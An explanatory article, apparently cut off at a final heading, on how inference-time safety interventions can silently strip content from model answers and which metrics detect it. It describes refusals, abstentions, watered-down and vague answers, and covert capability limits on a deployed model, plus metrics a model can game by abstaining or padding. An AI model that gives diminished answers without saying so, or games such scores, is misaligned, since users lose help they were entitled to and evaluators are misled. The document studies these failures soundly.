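# What inference-time safety interventions cost in informativeness and helpfulness, and how to measure it

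## What are these interventions, and what can they take away from an answer?

Training sets a language model's weights, the billions of numbers it uses to produce text. Inference is the later phase, when the model uses those weights to respond to what people type. An inference-time intervention changes the model's computations or its prompt during this phase, without changing the weights. Developers use these interventions to reduce false statements and harmful content. An intervention may do this by making the model more accurate or more discerning, but it may also do it by making the model say less. The scores that researchers usually report do not always distinguish between the two.

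*Inference-Time Intervention* (Li, Patel and colleagues, 2023) uses the phrase more narrowly, as the name of one method (ITI) in a much larger family.

### How a model produces text

Models read and write text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. In an example from Raschka, a machine-learning educator, the prompt is "Every effort moves you". The model processes the prompt and gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit. A higher logit means the token is more likely to come next. Software converts the logits into probabilities, then picks either the most probable token or a random one weighted by probability. If it picks a comma, the program appends the comma to the prompt and runs the model again on the longer text. This repeats until the model emits a special end token or the answer reaches a length limit. The end token is chosen by its score like any other token,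 so an intervention that happens to raise that score will shorten the answer.

A language model converts tokens into logits through a stack of layers. The model holds a long list of numbers for each token, and each layer uses that list to compute a result, which it adds to the list. These intermediate numbers are the activations, which Anthropic describes as patterns of neural activity. Within each layer, attention heads carry information from one position in the text to another. Each head gives every earlier token a weight and passes on information from that token in proportion to its weight. In an example from Hugging Face's *Deep dive into Text Generation Inference with LLMs*, "capital" and "France" matter most for predicting what follows "The capital of France is".

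After the last layer, a matrix converts the list at the last position into logits. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) explains that every component changes the running list by adding to it. A developer can therefore change the outcome by adding something too.

### Where the four interventions act

A steering vector is a direction that the developer adds to a model's activations as it answers. The developer finds this direction by recording activations while the model shows some behaviour and while it does not, then taking the difference. For example, if customers keep coaxing a shop's support chatbot into playing a foul-mouthed "unfiltered" character, the operator could steer it back towards its professional role. In January 2026 Anthropic described a test of this idea on open models, using 1,100 attempts to talk a model out of its safeguards. Steering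 towards the ordinary assistant role substantially reduced the rate of harmful replies.

Contrastive decoding acts later, on the logits. Suppose someone asks a model to describe a photograph of a kitchen with a kettle on the counter. Kitchens in the training data often had fruit bowls, so "fruit" gets a high score although the picture shows none. The software runs the model again on a blurred copy of the photograph, where "fruit" still scores well but "kettle" does not. Subtracting these scores from the original ones pushes "fruit" down and leaves "kettle" ahead. *Steer Model beyond Assistant* (2026) instead uses contrastive decoding to adjust how closely a model follows its system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer places before the user's message.

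With attention reweighting, the developer changes how much weight the model's attention heads give to chosen parts of the input. For example, when a tenant pastes in a forty-page lease and marks the clause on deposits, the software raises the model's attention to the marked words. *Spectral Attention Steering for Prompt Highlighting* (2026) develops a method for such highlighting. Developers can also reduce attention. In *The Intrusion Pathway* (2026), a mask on roughly 1% of heads limited the information they took from distracting text. This recovered an average of 57% of the accuracy lost to the distraction across four tasks.

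A refusal nudge changes only the model's input. For example, a bank might use the system prompt to instruct its assistant to decline tax questions unless it is sure of the answer. Under a typical prompt from *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023), the model should reply "I have no comment" unless it is "completely certain of the answer".

The boundaries between these families are somewhat unclear. *A Coin Flip Per Token* (2026) sorts steering into prompt-based, activation-level and decoding-time methods, and attention reweighting doesn't clearly fit any of them. ITI adds vectors to the outputs of selected attention heads, but it still counts as steering because it doesn't change the attention weights.

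### Why developers use them

Retraining a large model takes data, computing time and new testing. ITI needed as few as 40 labelled samples to find its directions, and because it adds only one constant vector per layer, Li and colleagues put the computation it adds at inference at close to zero. Goyal and Daumé (2026), in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff*, call steering a lightweight alternative to finetuning. They also study using it to correct over-refusal, such as when a model refuses to explain how to make a realistic prop knife for a play.

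Prompts are even quicker to change. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 reports that some replies in conversations about suicide and self-harm were worse than before. Anthropic largely addressed this by updating its chat product's system prompt, and left the training fix for later releases.

Some interventions make a model less efficient to run. Contrastive decoding in its usual form needs a second pass through the model for every token. *Spectral Attention Steering for Prompt Highlighting* points out that editing the full attention matrix is incompatible with the optimised attention software that makes modern models fast.

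Most of these methods have a strength setting, often written α. Li and colleagues had no theoretical argument for its best value. They advise users to find it by trial and error, setting it higher if they are most concerned about false answers and lower if they also need helpful ones. In their tests, stronger steering made the model answer "I have no comment" more often.

Few researchers have looked for subtler costs. Goyal and Daumé tabulated the side-effect checks used for twelve earlier methods and benchmarks. Eight included tests of coherence or performance on standard benchmarks, and four included neither. A model can pass such checks, writing fluently and doing well on a multiple-choice exam, while its free-form answers contain half the information they used to, because the exam doesn't test how much the model chooses to say.

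### How an answer loses value

Suppose someone asks, "Can I clean the bathroom with bleach and vinegar together?" Each of the invented answers below shows one kind of loss.

| Kind of loss | Answer |
|---|---|
| None | No. Together they give off chlorine gas, which can injure your lungs. Use only one of them, and rinse it away fully before you use anything else. If you have already mixed them, leave the room and get fresh air. |
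| Open refusal | I'm sorry, I can't help with combining chemicals. |
| Abstention | I have no comment. |
| Fewer claims | Don't mix bleach and vinegar. |
| Vaguer claims | Some cleaning products can be unpleasant in combination, so take care. |
| Omission of the most important content | Bleach kills germs and vinegar dissolves limescale. Wear gloves, and keep both off natural stone. |
| Damaged text | Bleach, the white breath of the room, and vinegar the breath the room the clean of clean. |

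A person who gets a refusal can see it and ask elsewhere, and a researcher can count refusals by searching for stock phrases. Readers can notice damaged text just as easily, and it tends to appear when steering is too strong. Anthropic found that strong steering away from the assistant role sometimes produced mystical, poetic prose regardless of the prompt. *Steering Language Models Before They Speak* (2026) warns that disturbing the activations can degrade fluency or reasoning, and a flaw in reasoning is harder to spot than a garbled sentence.

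Users can see when a model abstains, but abstaining can still raise its score. In *TruthfulQA*, a set of 817 questions that invite popular misconceptions, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) count an answer as truthful if it asserts nothing false. They note that a model that replies "No comment" to every question would be perfectly truthful, so they also scored informativeness, meaning whether an answer reduces the uncertainty raised by the question. Their best model, a version of GPT-3 with a prompt that encouraged truthfulness, gave true answers 58% of the time, but answers that were both true and informative only 21% of the time.

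The other three losses are silent. The sentences are fluent, no refusal phrase appears, and the measured error rate stays level or falls.

An answer with fewer claims is less likely to contain an error, even if the model is no better at telling true claims from false ones. If each claim has an independent 5% chance of being wrong, an answer with ten claims has about a 40% chance of containing at least one error, and an answer with three claims has about a 14% chance.

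Image captioning offers a real example, since researchers can check each object a model mentions against the picture. One method compared in *Entropy-Gated Dynamic Rectification for Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) cut the share of captions with an invented object from 53% to 36%. But its captions were also 18% shorter, and the share of invented objects among all those mentioned did not improve. Even the share of invented objects among those mentioned can fall just because a model stops sooner. *Mitigating Object Hallucinations via Sentence-Level Early Intervention* (2025) found that models describe fewer real objects and invent more as captions grow longer, so cutting off the end removes the least reliable part.

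A vague claim is true in more circumstances than a precise one, so "some cleaning products can be unpleasant in combination" would be hard to get wrong. In an extreme example from *TruthfulQA*, the smallest version of GPT-3 was asked what happens if you smash a mirror and replied, "You smash a mirror."

An error count misses omissions because it covers only what the answer contains. The sixth bleach answer makes only true claims, and more of them than the curt "Don't mix bleach and vinegar", but it is by far the more dangerous of the two. To detect an omission, someone has to know in advance which fact belongs in the answer. *COVERAGE-TRACE* (2026) applies this approach to summaries, using pairs in which one summary covers a designated detail of the source, such as "nearly three quarters" or "titanium", and the other omits it.

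Users may have no way of noticing either. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it limited the model's effectiveness on requests about developing frontier language models. According to the original notice, quoted in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026), the limits would "not be visible to the user" and would work through prompt modification, steering vectors or a light form of fine-tuning, on about 0.03% of traffic. Only the prompt changes and steering vectors count as inference-time interventions, because fine-tuning changes the model's weights. Researchers protested within hours. Anthropic apologised and said it would make the limits visible, as *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reported, and it now routes such requests openly to a less capable model. Anthropic weakened these answers on purpose,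 so the episode doesn't measure how much ordinary safety steering weakens answers by accident.

Anthropic's guidance for its models treats this as a fault. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell and Carlsmith) lists needless refusals, wishy-washy responses, and help with "a watered-down version of the task without telling the user why" among the signs of over-caution, and adds that unhelpfulness is never trivially safe.

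### Length, informativeness and helpfulness

Word count is a useful warning sign that an answer has lost content, but it isn't a reliable measure. "Paris" is a complete answer to a question about the capital of France, while four paragraphs of caveats about bleach can contain no usable fact. In *Targeting the Attention Heads Behind Object Hallucination in LLaVA* (2026), another captioning experiment, average caption length fell by more than half, from 61.1 words to 29.6, but the share of the objects in the picture that the captions mentioned fell by only about a tenth, from 0.78 to 0.70. Steering doesn't always shorten captions much. With the method in *Tell Models Where to Deviate* (2026), the average went from 75.64 words to 74.45, so brevity can't be the main explanation for the method's lower error scores. However, a caption can stay the same length and still replace specific objects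 with padding.

In the loose sense of informativeness, a false answer can count as informative if it is relevant. For example, the instructions to human raters for the *TruthfulQA* questions in *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (2022) count "7 years of bad luck" as an informative answer about the smashed mirror. The strict sense counts only content that is correct, relevant and specific. It is the right sense for measuring what an intervention removes from an answer, because under the loose one, removing a confident falsehood would count as a loss.

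Helpfulness depends on the person as well as the text. Askell and Carlsmith say it includes the goal behind a request and the unstated standards a reply should meet. Someone who is coughing after mixing bleach and vinegar needs to be told to leave the room. A correct paragraph on the chemistry would be more informative but less helpful. If someone asks how to gas a neighbour, withholding the method removes information without reducing helpfulness, because the request has no legitimate purpose.

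Holding back can be the helpful choice when a user has not yet supplied what the task requires. *Found in Conversation* (2026) tested four interventions meant to make models hold back in conversations where the user revealed a problem piece by piece. In one, the system prompt instructed the model to wait until the user had stated every necessary value. None of the four raised accuracy consistently, and accuracy fell in many model-intervention combinations.

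## Which metrics reveal that an answer has become less informative?

Researchers need a score that rises when an answer conveys more so that they can detect lost content. They usually ask a judge whether a short answer is informative. They can count the relevant facts in a long answer, or the objects mentioned in an image caption. None of these scores detects every kind of loss, and combining them carelessly with an error rate can hide a loss they did detect.

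### Truth and informativeness scores

Papers that use *TruthfulQA* often report the shares of true and informative answers along with a combined score, written True×Info. For the combined score, Lin and colleagues counted the answers that were both true and informative. Some later researchers multiply the two shares instead, which gives a different number.

Multiplying the share of true answers by the share of informative ones gives the share that are both only when truth and informativeness are statistically independent. Abstentions break that independence because they count as true but uninformative, so the product tends to overstate the share that are both when an intervention makes a model abstain. Suppose a model gives 100 answers, of which 70 are true and 70 are informative. The product is 49%, but if all 30 uninformative answers are abstentions, only 40 answers are both true and informative.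 In general, if t is the share of true answers and i the share of informative ones, the share that are both lies between t + i − 1 (or zero, if that is negative) and the smaller of t and i.

*Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering* (Dalili, Narayanan and colleagues, 2026) avoids the problem by scoring each answer 1 or 0 for truth and 1 or 0 for informativeness, multiplying the two scores, and only then averaging. The paper's steering method normally pushes less when the model's activations already point in the truthful direction. In a test on Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, removing this feature raised the share of true answers from 74.8% to 81.5% but lowered the share of informative answers from 88.2% to 52.1%. The share of answers that were both true and informative fell from 63.6% to 34.3%, whereas multiplying the averages would have given 42.5%. The lowest share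 possible with these averages is 33.6%, so nearly every uninformative answer must have counted as true.

Dividing the reported share of answers that were both true and informative by the share that were informative gives the proportion of informative answers that were true. This was 44% with no steering, 72% with the full method and 66% with the feature removed. Removing the feature raised the truth score even though informative answers became less accurate.

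The formula used to combine truthfulness and informativeness can change which method ranks first. Dalili and colleagues compared eight steering methods on Falcon-7B, another small model. With SphericalSteer, 62.9% of answers were true and 71.6% were informative. Multiplying these rates gives 45.0%, which would rank the method first, but only 37.7% of its answers were both true and informative, which ranks it fourth.

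The combined scores in *REAL* (Zhan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) and *TRACESTEER* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) equal the share of true answers multiplied by the share of informative answers. Readers can work out only a range for the share of answers that are both true and informative. In one *REAL* result for Llama 2 7B Chat, 77.6% of answers were true and 27.6% were informative. The reported score is 21.4%, but the actual share could be anywhere from 5% to 28%. In the main *TRACESTEER* result, 57.4% were true and 89.3% were informative, which gives a narrower range of 47% to 57%. The uncertainty is greatest when many answers are uninformative, which is when an accurate figure matters most.

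Judges also apply different standards of informativeness. Zhan and colleagues instructed GPT-5 mini to require "substantial, concrete, and relevant detail", such as mechanisms, names, dates or figures. Their rubric marks a bare "No, that's false" as uninformative. For *TRACESTEER*, Zhang and colleagues asked a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, whether the answer "is informative and directly attempts to answer the question", but did not define "informative". "No, that's false" could easily pass this test because it does attempt to answer the question.

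The resulting scores can differ widely. Using a strict rubric, Zhan and colleagues rated 23% of the answers from an unsteered Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as informative. Dalili and colleagues, who used a version of Llama 2 fine-tuned as a judge, gave the base version of the same model 86%. Some of the difference may come from the model versions and prompts, but much of it probably comes from the rubric. Informativeness scores are therefore useful for comparing a model with and without an intervention under one judge, but nearly meaningless for comparing results across papers.

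A yes-or-no judge misses partial losses of information even when its rubric is clear. It will usually still rate an answer as informative after the answer shrinks from six useful facts to two. Neither rubric requires the details to be true, so a detailed falsehood can be rated informative. Only the combined score for truth and informativeness, calculated for each answer, excludes it.

*TruthfulQA* also has a multiple-choice version, in which researchers compare how likely the model is to produce each of several prepared answers instead of having it write one. Zhang and colleagues found that scores on this version can improve while written answers become much less informative. They steered LLaDA-8B-Instruct, a diffusion language model, which fills in a masked answer over several passes instead of writing from left to right. When they removed a penalty on large steering vectors, the model ranked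 a true answer above every false one on 37% of questions, up from 22% with no steering, but only 11% of its written answers were informative, down from 82%.

*HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) reports that *TruthfulQA* has leaked into training data, contains some incorrect reference answers and penalises models too heavily. An intervention that restores memorised answers to leaked questions may do little for new ones.

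### Claim precision, recall and F1

Longer answers contain many claims, so a single label for the whole answer is too coarse. In 2023 Min and colleagues introduced FActScore, which uses a language model to split a text into atomic facts, short statements that each contain one piece of information. A checker compares each fact with Wikipedia, and the score is precision, the share of facts that Wikipedia supports. In 2024 Wei and colleagues published LongFact, a set of prompts that call for long factual answers, and SAFE, a checker that uses Google Search. They also added a form of recall, the number of supported facts divided by a target number.

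Precision can rise even when an answer loses correct information. Suppose an answer about a nineteenth-century engineer makes 20 claims, of which 16 are true. An intervention cuts it to 10 claims, of which 9 are true. A complete answer would cover 24 relevant facts, and each true claim in these two answers matches a different one. The last column of the table below adds ten trivial truths to the shortened answer, such as "She was a person" and "She had parents". F1 is the harmonic mean of precision P and recall R, or 2PR/(P + R).

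| | Original | Shortened | Shortened, then padded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims | 20 | 10 | 20 |
| True claims | 16 | 9 | 19 |
| Precision | 80% | 90% | 95% |
| Coverage of the 24 relevant facts | 67% | 38% | 38% |
| F1 using that coverage | 0.73 | 0.53 | 0.54 |
| F1 using a target of 24 facts | 0.73 | 0.53 | 0.86 |

The intervention removed three of the four errors but also seven of the sixteen correct claims, so F1 falls. That drop doesn't show whether the exchange was worthwhile, because F1 weights precision and recall equally, and someone checking a drug dose might care far more about the errors.

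Padding can inflate F1 with a target number of claims, because any true claim counts towards the target. SAFE partly remedies this by discarding irrelevant claims. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) dropped this step from their checker in *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*. They saw no completely irrelevant statements in the responses they examined, and earlier research had found that the filter also removes relevant facts. But those responses came from an ordinary model, and an intervention that rewards safe statements could produce more padding.

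Another weakness of the target number is that it depends on how much a particular group of models happens to write. Jafari, Allan and Iyyer (2026) point out in *Beyond Precision* that Wei and colleagues set it at the median number of claims those models produced. The right number of facts depends instead on the question and on how much detail the person wants.

Jafari and colleagues instead build a list of reference facts for each question. Their software retrieves documents, uses a language model to split them into atomic facts, and keeps one fact from each group of near-duplicates. A judge checks whether the answer expresses or implies each fact, and recall is the share of the list that the answer covers. Padding an answer with trivial facts such as "She had parents" no longer raises the score, because such facts are unlikely to be on the list.

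Their method can also give important facts more weight. A judge rates each fact from 1 to 5 for relevance to the question (r) and for salience, or how central it is to the topic (s). The importance of the fact is then

α(r − 1)/4 + β(s − 1)/4,

where α and β set the balance between relevance and salience. Importance-weighted recall is the total importance of the facts that the answer covers, divided by the total importance of all the facts on the list.

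The weights matter for answers like the reply about bleach and vinegar that left out the toxic gas. Take five reference facts, with invented ratings and both α and β set to one half:

| Reference fact | Relevance | Salience | Importance | In the answer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The mixture gives off chlorine gas | 5 | 5 | 1.000 | No |
| Anyone who has mixed them should leave the room | 5 | 4 | 0.875 | No |
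| Bleach kills germs | 2 | 2 | 0.250 | Yes |
| Vinegar dissolves limescale | 2 | 1 | 0.125 | Yes |
| Both can damage natural stone | 2 | 1 | 0.125 | Yes |

The answer covers three of the five facts, so its plain recall is 60%, but its importance-weighted recall is only 21%. Weighting can also improve an intervention's score, if the model drops minor details and keeps the essentials. Jafari and colleagues found that ordinary models already covered highly important facts better than the full set of facts.

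Comparing the number of claims a model makes with the number of reference facts helps identify answers that are long but not especially complete. On 200 LongFact prompts, GPT-4o mini made 5.2 claims per reference fact and covered 42.6% of the facts, with a precision of 38.6%. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite made 8.1 claims per fact but covered only slightly more of the facts, 44.4%, and its precision was ten points lower.

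All these figures depend on the evidence the checker consults. On a benchmark of biographies of 183 people, Jafari and colleagues measured a precision of 13.3% for GPT-4o mini, while Zhao and colleagues measured 94.5% for GPT-4o on short biographies from the same benchmark. GPT-4o is the stronger model, but most of the gap probably comes from the checking. Jafari and colleagues counted a claim as supported only if their retrieved passages backed it up. Zhao and colleagues checked Wikipedia, then searched Google for anything they hadn't found there.

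When a metric checks claims against a narrow source, a model can score higher by leaving out true details. FActScore checks each biography against one Wikipedia page. In an example from Zhao and colleagues, a biography of the actor Lanny Flaherty correctly states that Taylor Hackford directed *The Devil's Advocate*, but FActScore marks this as an error because Flaherty's page doesn't mention it. An intervention that removed such details would raise the measured precision without removing any falsehoods. On 786 claims that people had checked with full internet access, FActScore agreed with the human majority 70% of the time, SAFE 84% and Zhao and colleagues' own checker 89%.

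### Why precision falls as answers get longer

Shorter answers tend to be more precise even when nobody has tried to make the model more truthful. Zhao and colleagues asked GPT-4o for biographies, changing only the requested length in the prompt. The share of correct claims fell from 94.5% at 100 words to 92.2% at 200 and 90.5% at about 500. For 140 other subjects, such as the Hendra virus, precision fell from 98.1% at 100 words to 96.9% at 500.

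One of the three explanations they tested was that early errors lead to later ones. To check this, they put a mistake in the first sentence of a biography, such as the wrong birth date for Harrison Ford, and let the model continue. The rest of the biography was 91.2% correct, compared with 90.8% when they left the first sentence as the model wrote it. Errors clustered slightly, with a correlation of about 0.1 between neighbouring claims, but the correlation disappeared beyond the next claim.

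Precision seems to fall because the model runs out of facts it can state reliably. It fell more when the model kept writing about one topic than when it moved between several. The biographies fit this explanation, since their opening sentences were 97% correct and their second sentences 92%. The amount of preceding text does not appear to be the cause, since new passages were about equally precise however much text came before them.

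Shortening an answer can remove most of its correct claims for a small gain in precision. As a rough estimate, if the number of claims is proportional to the number of words, a 500-word biography has five times as many claims as a 100-word one. If precision is 94.5% for the shorter biography and 90.5% for the longer one, about 89.5% of the additional claims are correct. Cutting the biography to 100 words would therefore raise precision by four percentage points but remove almost four-fifths of the correct claims.

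### Object recall and combined scores for captions

The usual error measure for image captions is CHAIR, which compares the objects in a caption with a list of those in the picture. Its two forms are CHAIRs, the share of captions that mention at least one invented object, and CHAIRi, the share of all object mentions that are invented. A caption that mentions no objects makes no errors on either form, but it scores zero on object recall, the share of the listed objects that the caption mentions.

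Shi, Yang and Liu (2025), in *Exposing Hallucinations to Suppress Them*, report both kinds of measure for several methods on LLaVA-1.5 7B, a small open model. The methods include VCD, which is contrastive decoding with a distorted copy of the picture, and OPERA, which penalises a suspicious attention pattern during generation. Shi and colleagues' own method generates a new picture from the model's first caption, so that any invented objects become visible, and then steers the model away from that picture and towards the original.

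| Method | CHAIRs | CHAIRi | Object recall | Caption length | HAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 53.0% | 14.0% | 81.0% | 92.2 | 0.730 |
| OPERA | 47.8% | 14.6% | 76.8% | 98.7 | 0.726 |
| VCD | 48.7% | 14.9% | 77.3% | 100.4 | 0.725 |
| Shi and colleagues' method | 47.8% | 12.7% | 80.1% | 92.4 | 0.746 |

Shi and colleagues observe that nearly all the methods lose recall, and every method in the table does. (They also list a fourth, ICD, with a recall of 16.31%, but this is probably a copying error because it almost exactly matches its CHAIRi of 16.3%.) OPERA and VCD look successful on CHAIRs alone, but their captions mentioned fewer of the real objects, and a slightly larger share of the objects they mentioned were invented. The captions were also longer, so a length check would not have detected the lost recall. Some of the figures for existing methods come from an earlier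 paper, so small differences between rows may not mean much.

The last column is a combined score that Shi and colleagues call HAR, for hallucination and recall. If r is object recall and q is one minus the hallucination rate, then

HAR = (1 + β²)qr / (β²q + r).

The formula in the paper has a misplaced bracket, but the version here reproduces the paper's scores if the hallucination rate is the average of CHAIRs and CHAIRi. A β above 1 gives more weight to recall. At β = 1, the setting the paper reports, HAR is the harmonic mean of q and r, just as F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. OPERA and VCD both have a lower HAR than the model with no intervention.

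A large fall in errors can leave HAR almost unchanged. On a newer small model, LLaVA-NeXT 7B, Shi and colleagues' method cut CHAIRs from 22.4% to 6.6%, but recall also fell, from 64.4% to 60.2%, and the captions became 29% shorter. HAR rose only from 0.736 to 0.738.

HAR can also hide a loss, because fewer errors can compensate for lower recall. Shi and colleagues tested a version of their method that only pushed the model away from the generated picture, without pulling it towards the original. HAR rose slightly, from 0.730 to 0.736, and captions became about a tenth longer, but recall fell from 81.0% to 76.6%. Many of the captions repeated themselves or described a single object. Reports of HAR should therefore include recall.

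A model can raise object recall by guessing objects that often appear in similar scenes, although CHAIR counts the wrong guesses as hallucinations. Neither measure covers colours, positions or actions, so "A dog, a bench and a tree" can score as well as a sentence explaining that the dog has wrapped its lead around the bench.

### Specificity

Claim counts similarly don't measure how specific each claim is. "The bridge opened in the 1800s" and "the bridge opened in 1847" each count as one true claim. If an intervention makes a model replace exact dates with centuries, precision will stay level or rise, and F1 computed against a target number of claims won't fall either.

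Information theory can measure the difference in bits. Suppose a reader knows that the bridge opened in the 1800s and considers all 100 years equally likely. "In 1847" reduces 100 possibilities to one, which provides log₂ 100, or about 6.6 bits of information. "In the 1840s" leaves ten possibilities and provides about 3.3 bits. "In the 1800s" provides zero bits because the reader already knows the century.

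A vaguer answer is not always worse. If a model is 50% sure that the answer is 1847 and 95% sure that it is in the 1840s, the exact year gives 3.3 bits of correct information on average and the decade gives 3.2, but the exact year is wrong half the time and the decade only one time in twenty. A fair test of specificity therefore has to measure both how often the model is right and how precise its answers are.

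This calculation is hard to apply to ordinary prose, because nobody knows what each reader already considers likely. Detailed reference facts are a practical substitute. Jafari and colleagues instruct their extraction model to preserve dates, quantities and names. If the reference fact is "the bridge opened in 1847", an answer that gives only the century doesn't imply it, so a strict judge will mark the fact as missing. A lenient judge may mark it as present, so researchers should test the judge on pairs of exact and vague answers before relying on it. Specificity is also a criterion in the rubric that Zhan and colleagues use, but the rubric's yes-or-no label can't show that an answer has lost one date and kept another.

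### What each metric catches

The table leaves out damaged text, which readers can usually notice for themselves.

| Metric | Refusal or abstention | Fewer claims | Vaguer claims | Key fact omitted | How to fool it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth score | No | No | No | No | Abstain |
| Informativeness judge | Yes | Only if little is left | Depends on the rubric | Rarely | Add detail, true or false |
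| Share both true and informative | Yes | Only if little is left | Depends on the rubric | Rarely | Give one safe, concrete fact |
| Claim precision | No | No | No | No | Keep only the safest claims |
| F1 with a target number of facts | Yes | Yes | No | No | Pad with trivial truths |
| Recall of reference facts | Yes | Yes | If the facts are exact and the judge is strict | Counts as one fact among many | Write at great length, errors included |
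| Importance-weighted recall | Yes | Mainly for important facts | If the facts are exact and the judge is strict | Yes | Write at great length, errors included |
| CHAIR | No | No | No | No | Mention few objects |
| Object recall | Yes | Yes, for objects | No | Counts as one object among many | Guess likely objects |
| HAR | Yes | Partly | No | Barely | Offset lost objects with fewer errors |

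## Which tests of helpfulness catch the loss, and which miss it?

Papers on inference-time interventions usually include some evidence that the model is still useful, most commonly a perplexity score, a multiple-choice exam or a set of school mathematics problems. These tests detect serious damage, but a model can do well on all three while its answers to ordinary questions become less informative. Comparing or grading whole answers comes closer to measuring helpfulness, but the usual methods can also miss lost content.

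### Perplexity, MMLU and GSM8K

Perplexity measures how predictable a text is to a language model. If the model gives the N tokens of a text the probabilities p₁ to p_N, each calculated from the tokens before it, the perplexity is

exp(−(1/N) Σ ln pᵢ).

If every token has a probability of one half, the perplexity is 2. Garbled text contains many improbable tokens, so researchers treat low perplexity as a sign of fluency.

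Vague text can have low perplexity too, because specific details are often the least predictable part of a sentence. Suppose nine of a sentence's ten tokens have a probability of 0.5 and the tenth, an exact year, has a probability of 0.01. The perplexity is about 3.0. Replacing the year with a vaguer word of probability 0.5 lowers it to 2.0, which looks like an improvement. *LLM Self-Recognition* (2026) points out that a repetitive loop also often has low perplexity. Goyal and Daumé measured perplexity only on replies to neutral requests, because a model that just says "I cannot answer" can seem misleadingly fluent.

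In *When Steering Shifts Discourse*, Adarsh, Huang and colleagues (2026) looked for changes that perplexity might miss. They steered three small open models towards and away from traits such as wealth-seeking, and used a language model to score 15 features of the answers. Ambiguity rose significantly in 94% of the model and dataset combinations, and contradiction in 91%. The use of evidence fell in 49% and rose in 33%. No feature's correlation with perplexity exceeded 0.38.

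MMLU is a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects. Researchers can score it by comparing the logits of the possible answers, without having the model write anything. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) uses this method. An intervention can shorten ordinary answers by raising the end token's score without changing how the model ranks A, B, C and D. A steering vector that acts on every new token can also divert a long answer at any of hundreds of points, while it has only one chance to change the choice of letter.

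GSM8K consists of school mathematics problems. The model usually writes out its working, so the test can reveal damage to multi-step reasoning. But the grader checks only the final number, so a model loses no marks for stopping as soon as it has the number. The test can therefore miss an intervention that cuts answers short, which matters for questions such as one about a drug's side effects, where the user may need everything after the first sentence.

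Steering the diffusion model in the previous section raised its multiple-choice score on *TruthfulQA* but removed most of the information from its written answers, so a multiple-choice test can miss the loss. The evidence on MMLU is less direct. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) summarises earlier experiments by Panickssery and colleagues, in which large steering strengths damaged open-ended text, while strengths of +1 and −1 lowered MMLU scores by only a couple of points. Because the strengths differed, these results don't establish that MMLU would have missed the damage.

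MMLU can also show a loss more clearly than tests of open-ended answers do. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), one form of honesty steering cut Llama 3.3 70B's MMLU score by 16 points, a sharper decline than on two open-ended tests. The method was intervening on harmless inputs that needed no correction.

A fall in MMLU score is therefore a good reason to worry, but a steady score is only weak evidence that helpfulness is unchanged. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026) found that accuracy on MMLU and TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, typically changed by less than 5%, and concluded that steering preserves general capabilities. This result is good evidence that the models could still retrieve facts, but much weaker evidence that they still included those facts in longer answers.

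Adding tests doesn't help if none of them measures content. Yang and colleagues compared 23 methods on eleven side-effect measures, including language understanding, bias and instruction-following. They told the relevance judge to rate answers "regardless of grammar, coherence, or informativeness", and the fluency judge to ignore informativeness too. The other nine don't measure how much correct information an answer contains.

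Averaging the measures can hide a loss that one of them detects. If one of eleven equally weighted scores falls by 55 percentage points and the others stay level, the average falls by only five points. Yang and colleagues found that ranking methods by false refusals gave a very different order from ranking them by most other side effects, so a good average is weak evidence that a method makes few false refusals.

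### Testing behaviour close to the target

Goyal and Daumé argue that researchers who change one behaviour should test related behaviours as well as unrelated skills. They use "specificity" to mean the ability to change only the intended behaviour, and they divide it into three kinds. General specificity means that fluency and unrelated abilities remain intact. Control specificity means that closely related behaviour remains intact. For example, a model being changed to reduce over-refusal should still refuse harmful requests. Robust specificity means that the related behaviour also holds under harder conditions, such as adversarial prompts or misleading documents.

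Of the twelve earlier methods and benchmarks in the paper's table, only one included a full check of related behaviour, and another included a partial one. None tested whether that behaviour persisted under harder conditions.

Goyal and Daumé tested five steering methods on four open models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. Three methods learned a direction by training on examples, one took the difference between average activations, and one removed a direction associated with false refusals after separating it from the direction for true refusals. They used 256 training examples and chose the steering strengths on a separate validation set.

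The first experiment tested five methods for reducing over-refusal. Four of them made every model more willing to answer harmless requests that sounded dangerous. MMLU, GSM8K and fluency scores did not decline significantly, except that one method cut Qwen 2.5 7B's MMLU accuracy from 62% to 33%. The models mostly still refused plainly harmful requests, but steering made all four more vulnerable to adversarial prompts.

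The goal of the second experiment was to make models follow a supplied passage when it contradicted what they had learned in training. The table shows the results for Llama 3.1 8B, steered with the difference between average activations.

| Test | No steering | With steering |
|---|---|---|
| Gives the answer in the updated passage | 35% | 52% |
| MMLU | 55% | 62% |
| GSM8K | 45% | 45% |
| Gives the original answer with no passage | 49% | 48% |
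| Gives the original answer despite a distracting passage | 46% | 25% |

The steered model kept its general scores and could still answer from memory, but irrelevant information misled it far more often. For example, a question about who won the 1994 US college basketball championship might come with a distracting passage that names the 1996 winner. Accuracy on such questions fell significantly for all five methods on all four models.

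These experiments didn't measure how much information the answers contained. In the first, any reply without a refusal phrase counted as compliance, and in the second, Goyal and Daumé checked short answers for an exact match. The experiments did show that good scores on unrelated exams don't guarantee good behaviour on tasks close to the one an intervention targets. If an intervention is meant to stop a model from making things up, the obvious related behaviour to test is how much the model still tells someone who asks an open question.

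### Preference judges and the problem of length

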